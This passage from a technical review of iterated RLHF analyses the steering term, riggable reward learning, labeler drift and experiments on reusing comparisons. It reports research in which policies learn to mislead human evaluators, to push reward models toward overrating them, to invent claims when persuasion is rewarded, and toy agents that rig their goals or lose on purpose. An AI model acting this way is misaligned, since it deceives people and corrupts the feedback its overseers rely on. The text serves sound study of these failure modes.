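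$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Standard training keeps only the first part. The steering term measures how changing the policy would alter the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score.

To calculate it, let $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on the policy's data. At the best fit, $\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=0$. If the policy changes slightly, $\phi^*$ must shift by just enough to keep this gradient at zero, so

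$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to $\phi$. The formula requires the loss to be strongly convex, so that there is a unique best fit and $H$ has an inverse.

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite this expression with *influence functions*, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point had slightly more weight. The influence of an output $y$ with loss $\ell(y;\phi)$ is

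$$\mathcal{I}(y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi^*).$$

A data point's influence on an average is its distance from that average. If 100 numbers average 5, giving the number 15 an extra weight of 1/100 should raise the average by about $10/100=0.1$. The actual increase is 0.099.

If the policy produces $y$ more often, the reward model's parameters move in the direction $\mathcal{I}(y)$. Whether this raises the policy's score depends on $\bar g$, the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's outputs. Including the steering term is therefore equivalent to ordinary policy training on the *effective reward*

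$$\tilde r(y) = r_{\phi^*}(y) + \langle \bar g,\,\mathcal{I}(y)\rangle.$$

The second part is a bonus or penalty for how $y$, as training data, would change the next reward model. When the labels are comparisons, the formula uses the influence of the whole pair, averaged over the second output, which Gauthier and colleagues draw from the reference policy.

### Does leaving out the steering term cause collapse?

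Gauthier and colleagues use the name *alignment collapse* for the loop mentioned earlier, in which retraining reinforces overratings. People's labels should lower the score of an overrated output, so a different process, described in an appendix to their paper, seems more plausible. By the time retraining corrects one error, the policy has already moved to outputs where the reward model makes others.

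They first study a simpler problem, in which people give each output a numerical score $U(y)$ and the reward model minimizes squared error. They prove that ordinary training can settle at a poor policy when the reward model is linear and the policy always produces the same output. To see why in one dimension, let the true utility be $10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which peaks at $y=2$, and let the reward model be $r(y)=wy$. The policy maximizes $wy-0.1y^2$, where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it chooses $y=5w$.

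Retraining leaves this policy unchanged at $y\approx3.96$, where the utility is only 3.1. The reward model scores that output correctly and has no error on its training data, but it is a straight line through zero, so it can't represent the fact that smaller values of $y$ would be better.

A leading policy avoids this mistake. The retrained reward model will assign the true utility to whichever output the policy chooses, so the policy maximizes $U(y)-0.1y^2$. It chooses about $y=1.94$, which has a utility of 9.99.

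This success is an instance of a more general fact. If the reward model includes a free constant and has no regularizer, the best squared-error fit makes the average score of the policy's outputs equal to their average true utility. The leader's objective is then exactly the true objective, so adding the steering term to the ordinary gradient gives the true gradient.

However, the term disappears in the mildest case of iterated RLHF, where the reward model class is realizable, the policy can produce every output, labels are unlimited and there is no regularizer. A pair's Bradley-Terry gradient, averaged over people's answers, is proportional to the error in the pair's predicted preference. In this case that error is zero for every pair, so no pair has any influence and retraining gives the same rewards whichever policy supplied the data.

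The steering term is zero when the reward model is correctly specified and unregularized, so omitting it cannot cause collapse in that case. The argument that omitting it causes collapse therefore applies to misspecified or regularized reward models, not to iterated RLHF in general. Problems in the realizable case come from too few labels or from outputs the policy never produces for labeling, and the formula for the steering term covers neither.

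### With comparisons, foresight can help or harm

Comparisons reveal differences in utility but not its level, so the guarantee for numerical scores does not automatically hold for comparisons. This matters in the earlier example with a curved preference, where people's utility is $-(y-1)^2$, the reward model is $r(y)=wy$, and training moves the policy's mean $m$ away from the reference policy's mean of zero.

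If both outputs in each pair come from the current policy, the fitted slope is $w=2-2m$, as before. If one comes from the reference policy, the slope is $w=2-m$. A leading policy maximizes $wm-\beta m^2/2$ with $w$ treated as a function of $m$. At $\beta=1$, the best mean under the true KL-penalized objective is 0.667.

| Source of the second output | Stable mean under ordinary training | Mean chosen with foresight |
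|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.667 |

When the comparisons include reference outputs, ordinary training moves the policy too far, and foresight corrects this. The fitted slope is an average over the region between the reference policy and the current one, so it is too steep at the current policy's mean. A leading policy instead maximizes the slope times $m$, which here equals its true average advantage over the reference policy.

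When both outputs come from the current policy, the result is reversed. The slope is correct at the current mean, so the ordinary gradient points in the right direction. (Full retraining overshoots at $\beta=1$, but smaller steps reach the best mean.) A leading policy stops at 0.4, short of people's ideal, because moving closer would flatten the fitted slope and lower its score.

Foresight also depends on the level of the reward, which the labels do not determine. The rewards $w(y-1)$ and $wy$ predict the same comparisons and give the same ordinary policy gradient. But with reference outputs in the comparisons, a leading policy would choose a mean of 1 under $w(y-1)$ instead of 0.667 under $wy$, because its gradient includes the effect of retraining. Measuring rewards relative to the reference policy's average would remove this ambiguity, but not the problem in the first row of the table.

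Gauthier and colleagues describe the policy as leader as naturally self-correcting, but they also note that outputs receive a bonus for pushing the reward model towards overestimating their reward. They prove only that ordinary training can settle at a poor policy in the linear problem with numerical scores, not that the leader's optimum is generally better by people's standards.

### The case for short-sighted learners

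The opposite proposal is to keep learners from benefiting from their influence on future data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive did not exist. For example, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A short-sighted learner gets no credit for that later gain.

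In these terms, ordinary policy training hides the incentive to influence the reward model, and the steering term reveals it. Krueger and colleagues prefer to keep such incentives hidden because a performance measure specifies the goal but not the acceptable ways of reaching it. Human feedback does not remove the problem, since a system could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

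*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) likewise warns that when an agent learns a reward function while maximizing it, feedback becomes a target of optimization. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on the environment and not on the agent's choices. RLHF approaches this ideal as the steering term goes to zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also distinguishes agents that account for future changes to their reward function from agents that ignore them.

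Making an agent short-sighted is harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues tested for short-sightedness with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent that cares only about the current reward should always defect, and agents trained with ordinary learning algorithms almost always did.

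The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with modified copies of the best. The agents then often cooperated, especially in large populations, although each one still learned only from its current reward. Selection over longer periods had favoured agents whose actions raised their own later rewards. Even without such selection, an algorithm called Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because its normal tendency to repeat moves made cooperation look rewarding.

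RLHF projects may contain a similar outer loop. If engineers run several versions over many rounds and keep the one with the highest final reward, they could select a policy that has shifted its reward model in its own favour, even if no gradient includes a steering term. Judging all versions on the same independent comparisons would weaken this selection effect.

Krueger and colleagues also tested *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

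Short-sighted training is not always better than foresight. In the example with numerical scores, it settles at a poor policy that foresight would avoid. Which is better depends on whether a policy that improves its score after retraining also improves the outcome for people.

### What the simulations show

Gauthier and colleagues turn the steering term into a training method called *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO). The exact term is too expensive for large models, so they replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the output itself. With numerical scores, the effective reward becomes

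$$r_\phi(y) - \gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. It lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones. The exact term does not guarantee this, so the approximation may be safer than the theory behind it.

However, the correction requires the true utility $U$. With $k=\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2$, the effective reward is $(1-k)\,r_\phi(y)+k\,U(y)$, so the policy trains partly on the true utility. In a simulation with a linear reward model, $k$ is 1.2 at the ideal output, so the true utility has weight 1.2 there and the learned reward has weight $-0.2$. It is therefore unsurprising that the policy ends up close to the ideal.

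The main simulation uses outputs with ten dimensions and a true utility that peaks at a single point. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it receives five new outputs and trains on the latest 50. Under standard training, the policy approaches the best output but then drifts away. The FPO policy reaches the best output, though this version of FPO also uses the true utility.

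In further tests with standard training, each repeated with five random seeds, enlarging the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. This fits the prediction that the steering term matters less when the reward model can represent the true utility.

Keeping all past outputs also brought standard training close to the best policy. Increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 outputs did not consistently prevent collapse. At five outputs per round, a buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, while the full history eventually contains 20,000 outputs. The policy can therefore return to a region after the buffer has dropped the data that corrected the reward model there. In this simulation, either a larger reward model or the full history was enough to get close to the best policy without foresight.

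The simulation also violated the derivation's assumption of strong convexity. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during training. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the least curved direction, was negative at every point and fell as low as −10.2. So none of these points was the kind of minimum that the steering formula assumes.

They found that the lower-compute approximation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the formula with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions). This supports using the approximation in place of the formula, but it does not show that the formula correctly predicts how retraining will change the reward model.

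### What the language model test shows

Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest selection score. Standard training used the reward model's score alone. The two versions of FPO added a correction:

- The *relaxed* version consults the true preferences to find out how far the reward model overrates each candidate.
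- The *lookahead* version estimates this error from the difference between the last two versions of the reward model, without consulting the true preferences during selection.

A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the "true" preferences in place of people. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

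| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Much of the relaxed version's advantage may come from its access to the true preferences. It had 184 more wins than losses against standard training, while the lookahead version had 41 more. The relaxed version also beat the lookahead version by about as much as it beat standard training. All three methods used the true preferences to label one selected answer per step, but the relaxed version also used them to evaluate all eight candidates, for a total of 4,000 evaluations over 500 steps.

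The remaining 78% does not exactly measure the value of access, because the two versions used different correction strengths and the lookahead estimate contains errors, although it correctly indicated whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases. A useful control would give standard training the same access to the true preferences during selection, without the steering formula.

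Another explanation is that the relaxed correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The frozen model rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text, so using its preferences favoured answers that the starting model would have been likely to write. The published comparisons do not include the starting model, and including it would have helped to test this explanation.

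The lookahead result is better evidence for foresight, but still weak. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win reduces the win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test can't show whether the difference would persist with another random seed.

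## What if the outputs shown change how people judge?

If earlier outputs affect how people answer as well as which pairs they see, the labels become biased, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. It is uncertain how often this happens in RLHF. Context clearly affects human judgements, and there is contested evidence that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, but very little is known about whether a policy's outputs change what labelers want.

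### Where the proof breaks

The proof that labels stay fair relied on each answer having the probability that the true parameters $\phi^*$ assign to it. Let $\phi^*$ now describe how people would judge if they had never seen the policy's outputs, and let $p_i$ be the actual probability that the labeler prefers the first output in comparison $i$. The average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i \mid H_{i-1}, x_i, y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}\big] = \big(p_i - \sigma(\Delta_i(\phi^*))\big)\,\nabla_\phi\Delta_i(\phi^*).$$

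The first bracket is zero when the label law is fixed. If $p_i$ depends on what earlier policies showed people, the bracket is generally nonzero, and the gradients are no longer a martingale difference sequence.

Suppose people would prefer an output 73% of the time without exposure to the policy's outputs and 78% of the time with it. Over 10,000 comparisons, exposure adds about 500 wins, while the earlier bound limits the chance error to 272 wins. Over a million comparisons, exposure adds 50,000 wins and the limit is about 2,700. More comparisons make the estimate more precise, but it converges to 78% instead of 73%. The labels reflect only the sum of the original preference and the shift, so if every labeler has had the same exposure, collecting more labels from them cannot separate the two.

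Random shifts in raters' judgment do less harm than persistent shifts in one direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) let the reward depend on the rater's state, such as stress or fatigue, and average the choice probabilities over states. If the states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like ordinary label noise. A persistent shift in one direction survives averaging even when raters are independent. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but does not measure biased labels. Most public evidence about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons.

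Even shifts in how people judge that cancel on average can distort the fitted rewards. If a reward difference of 1 becomes 0 or 2 with equal probability, people choose the better output 69% of the time instead of 73%, so the fitted difference is 0.80.

A shift in people's judgments can also reinforce itself. Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference policy produces them equally often, and people come to like whatever they see more of. The fitted reward difference between A and B is half the difference between their shares of the last policy's outputs. At $\beta=0.1$, a chance lead of 0.01 in A's fitted reward grows to 0.49 in six rounds of retraining. The policy then produces A 99% of the time, and people prefer A 62% of the time. If B had taken the early lead, the results for A and B would be swapped. This happens even though labels are unlimited and the reward model predicts people's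 answers correctly whichever output leads.

In this example, retraining amplifies small leads if full exposure would turn an even split into more than about 55 to 45. At $\beta=1$, the same exposure effect would fade. If people instead grew tired of what they saw most, the lead at $\beta=0.1$ would switch between A and B every round.

### Three ways to influence a label

The outputs labelers see may shift their standards. After a week of fluent answers, a labeler may stop giving credit for fluency. Comparisons offer some protection, because if a labeler becomes equally strict about both outputs in a pair, the reward difference between them stays the same. This protection fails if the labeler starts to give accuracy more weight relative to fluency.

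An output may also mislead people about its own quality without changing the label law, meaning the probability of each label for a given comparison. For example, the policy may find a false proof that people would always have approved. Their labels still measure their choices without bias, but those choices are a poor guide to quality. The label law changes only if the deception affects how people judge later comparisons, as when a labeler believes an invented statistic and then marks down an answer that contradicts it.

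Finally, seeing the outputs may change what people want. Their labels are then accurate about their current preferences, but someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

### How stable are labelers' standards?

Crowdworkers' judgements of one item depend on the items before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found this in three datasets, where a poor item could push the next rating up or down. In a study described in an abstract from Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), annotators each labelled a batch of 50 tweets and were less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the later it came in the batch. This held in all five versions of the task. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect,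 giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones.

Annotators' judgments do not always drift as they label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 items, and the other to 67. One annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 workers who each labelled 200 images. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. The paper follows three workers chosen because they drifted, so their curves do not show how common drift is.

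People's judgments also vary without any clear trend. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same chatbot exchange more than once. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings still differed by more than 15 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

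In the second dataset, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Most of these studies had people rate or categorize single items, so a change in strictness does not cancel out as it can when people compare two items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), however, ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. Their slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

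These studies give good evidence that order and time affect labels, but none of them had different labelers see different policies' outputs and then judge the same pairs. The closest observation from RLHF is the possible shift in crowdworkers' expectations that Bai and colleagues reported.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on misled evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

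People then judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each one. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table gives their approval and error rates. The last column covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
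|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance. Evaluators seemed to try just as hard with the trained models, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

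How well this represents ordinary RLHF is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognised a correct answer, so plausible arguments were the main thing left to reward. In the critics' reruns, the trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

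The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only this setting, out of three, and did not repeat the human study. The problem was milder in the programming setting, where the code cut about a third of the prompts.

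*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of people who lack time to check a long source. They still describe the deception as unintended.

The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF generally misleads evaluators, but not the finding that these trained models misled these evaluators. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk is greatest when the policy cannot easily find the right answer and its judge cannot check it.

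Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. It also increased vague wording by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1% on a test of political neutrality. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a receiver's belief. Against stubborn receivers, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This experiment rewarded persuasion directly, so it doesn't measure how often RLHF rewards persuasion.

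None of these experiments used the misled judgements in another round of training, so they test whether outputs can mislead people, but not how the error develops in iterated RLHF.

### When can an agent rig what it learns?

An agent that can influence its judges may be able to choose its own goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, separates learning about a goal from choosing one. A learning process gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. In this notation, the *uninfluenceable* processes from the previous section are those with

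$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over possible environments. The agent's actions can then only reveal which environment it is in, which is Bayesian updating about a fact.

A weaker property concerns the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of the episode. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average does not depend on the agent's policy, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian learner can choose which question to ask but cannot expect the answer to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. The average reward function is then a martingale.

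The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, either one equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
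| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second row, neither choice favours banking on average. But suppose the parents would disagree, with the mother saying "banker" and the father "doctor". The right goal is then certain to be banking if the mother is asked and medicine if the father is asked. No fact about the family could make both goals right, so the answer does not reveal a fact about the environment.

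In the third row, the child picks the goal by picking the parent. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, asking her yields 9 when the goal is banker and 0 when it is doctor. Asking the father yields 10 and 1, so asking the mother is worse for both goals. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to 9 as a banker and the father's leads to 1 as a doctor.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change the goal to the other side winning. With or without the change, the goal is for white to win half the time and for black to win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by changing the goal and then losing on purpose.

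RLHF can be uninfluenceable if the way people judge a given comparison stays fixed and the learner correctly updates a prior over true rewards. The usual estimates can be riggable even when labels are honest, because the rule for requesting comparisons can bias the estimates. If seeing outputs also changes how people judge, a Bayesian learner that assumes their way of judging is fixed is riggable too.

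### The price of a counterfactual goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes the reward function that the process would have learned under that default:

$$P(R\mid\mu) = \sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi_{\text{default}},\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

An agent told to maximize whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. If the goal is instead what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing the note doesn't help it.

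In simulations on a small grid, the default was to ask the mother. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, so its reward still gave half the weight to banking. It collected the banker's money, which scored 4.9 on its own measure but −0.1 on the doctor reward. The counterfactual agent scored 0.9 on the doctor reward. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0. These scores treat the mother's answer as correct by definition, so they do not test whether asking her was a good default.

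The designers have to make that choice in advance, and the agent must infer what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, according to the paper, so ruling out influence also rules out many useful corrections.

In RLHF, showing people only the reference policy's outputs would be a natural default, but it would give up the benefits of online collection. Recruiting new labelers for each round would avoid effects from earlier rounds, but the outputs they see could still mislead them.

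### Which changes of preference are legitimate?

An uninfluenceable process requires a fact that determines the right reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where a person's earlier and later selves disagree and no such fact is obvious. In its framework, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and evaluates events with a reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change $\theta$. A policy influences the reward if it makes $\theta$ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

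In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing them changes his rating to +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each step will show them if the interaction lasts three steps or more, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Bob would never want this before the change but would always want it afterward.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases.

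| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| What the person's would have been without the system | Gives up improvements on that course and can still reward influence |
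| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May permit little beyond inaction |
| The person's immediate reaction | Can reward clickbait |
| One judgement chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold, each of which must accept the policy over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They consider standard RLHF for language models close to the second row, because labelers judge outputs after reading them. An output that changes the reader's mind in its favour therefore gains an advantage even in a single-response interaction, so looking only one step ahead does not remove this incentive.

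The criterion in the last row requires that none of a person's possible selves be worse off than under inaction, which avoids having to decide which influence is legitimate. Bob's original self rejects every policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so only inaction qualifies. But changing people may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The mathematics cannot establish whether a change in people's judgment is harmful or welcome, because the same numbers can describe both. A labeler who learns from a policy's explanations to spot a subtle bug may change their later judgments of programs by the same amount as one who picks up a false belief about programming. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the labels, such as whether the programs work. For questions of taste or value, there may be no such check.

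The theory shows that incentives to change preferences can arise, but there is no direct evidence that RLHF has changed its labelers' preferences. None of the labeling studies above measured whether a policy's outputs had lasting effects on what people wanted.

### What does a frozen AI labeler avoid?

The standards of a frozen AI labeler cannot drift if it judges each pair without memory of the others. Its preferences also won't be different later.

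The protection weakens if the labeler judges many items together. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tests whether earlier documents affect later judgments by giving language models the same moderately relevant documents after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) attributes the resulting bias to context and looks for ways to reduce it. If a policy's outputs fill the batch, the probability of each label for a given pair again depends on the policy.

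Presentation can also affect a frozen labeler. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), swapping the order of two options changed the answers of all three models tested. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a position bias of 5.1% among human annotators and cites 25–75% for earlier GPT-4 and Claude judges. If engineers randomize the order, this bias does not depend on the policy, but it still makes the labels less informative.

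Outputs can still mislead a frozen labeler. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, the reward models were frozen during training, and the policy still learned to produce incorrect arguments that they scored highly. A person who discovers a trick can watch for it next time, but a frozen labeler will keep making the same mistake. Engineers can correct such mistakes by updating the labeler with new human judgements, but any effect the policy has had on how those people judge will then enter the labels too.

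## What have experiments shown about collecting and reusing comparisons?

In experiments, training works better when labelling continues throughout and when each new reward model also learns from old comparisons. Restarting the policy from the reference policy in every round makes the process more reliable. Researchers have improved results by reweighting old comparisons or choosing new pairs more carefully, but it is less clear how much those steps helped. In most of these experiments, a reward model or another language model supplied the labels, so they give little evidence about how people respond to a changing policy.

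### Labels at the start or throughout training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that their method performed poorly when all the labels were for clips from the start of training. In Pong, for example, this led to endless volleys. The standard version spread the same number of labels over the whole run. The comparison was one of a set of tests that each removed one feature of the method. The robotics tasks used 700 labels and five runs per version, and the Atari games generally used 5,500 labels and three runs. A program supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more true reward.

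Both versions had the same number of labels, so the result isolates the effect of timing. That effect is probably smaller for language models. The agents began with random behaviour, so the first clips showed almost nothing that a competent player does. A language model that has already learned from example answers starts much closer to good outputs.

The standard version collected fewer labels per step as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time the length of training doubled. The many early labels gave the reward model a sound start, and the later ones kept it up to date. Kim and colleagues' theory also supports large early batches, but with another large batch at the end.

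Contractors found it hard to keep to the labelling schedule, and their uneven pace may have concentrated their labels on narrow stretches of the agent's behaviour. On one robotics task, the agent's progress became irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human labels, so these results can't separate the effect of pace from that of ordinary labelling errors.

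### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons in place of people. Each of the four rounds used 1,000 instructions for new comparisons and 6,000 steps of policy training. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four. Each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results.

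The main danger was over-optimization, where the policy's score from the learned reward model keeps rising while its score from the labeler falls. In the first round, the labeler's score for the policy collapsed after the policy moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. When the researchers restarted the policy from the reference policy each round, all three ways of choosing the reward model's data prevented this collapse by round four.

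| Data for the new reward model | Comparisons used in round four | Labeler's score in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Every round pooled | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Fixed-size sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly higher than with the latest round only |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three, but no collapse |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that fresh comparisons help. The reward model in round four had no more data than the one in round one, yet training against it did not end in collapse. The newer comparisons covered outputs the policy reached during training, on which the first reward model had been unreliable.

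Pooling probably helps mostly because it provides more data. When the researchers drew a sample of fixed size from every round, mixing old and new comparisons helped only slightly. Pooling can also stabilize retraining by damping each round's changes, as shown earlier, but this experiment does not separate that effect from that of a larger dataset. Pooling also takes more computing time, because the work of fitting the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

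Most configurations gained little after round three. A small gap between the learned and simulated scores remained in every configuration, so four rounds reduced over-optimization without eliminating it.

The most robust starting point for each round was the reference policy, although restarting from it discards the previous round's policy training. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in round two, and its average score from the labeler stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become too alike for further training to change them much.

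A compromise was to start each round from a policy made by averaging the parameters of the previous starting point and the latest policy. Scores rose steadily over the rounds, but the seeds with the worst over-optimization did not recover. Fresh labels can correct a reward model without fixing a policy that has already trained on the reward model's errors.

The researchers also tried combining the reward models, which avoids refitting to a growing dataset. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. When they had 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score any model gave performed almost as well, by round four, as pooling the data. A larger reward model therefore reduced the advantage of pooling, much as it reduced collapse in the simulations by Gauthier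 and colleagues.

Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most, so Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of learned scores with the distribution of the labeler's scores. The two distributions diverged again whenever the policy moved far enough from the reference policy, even in round four. But this measure does not match scores to outputs, so two reward models that gave the same set of scores to different outputs would appear identical.

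### What a simulated labeler leaves out

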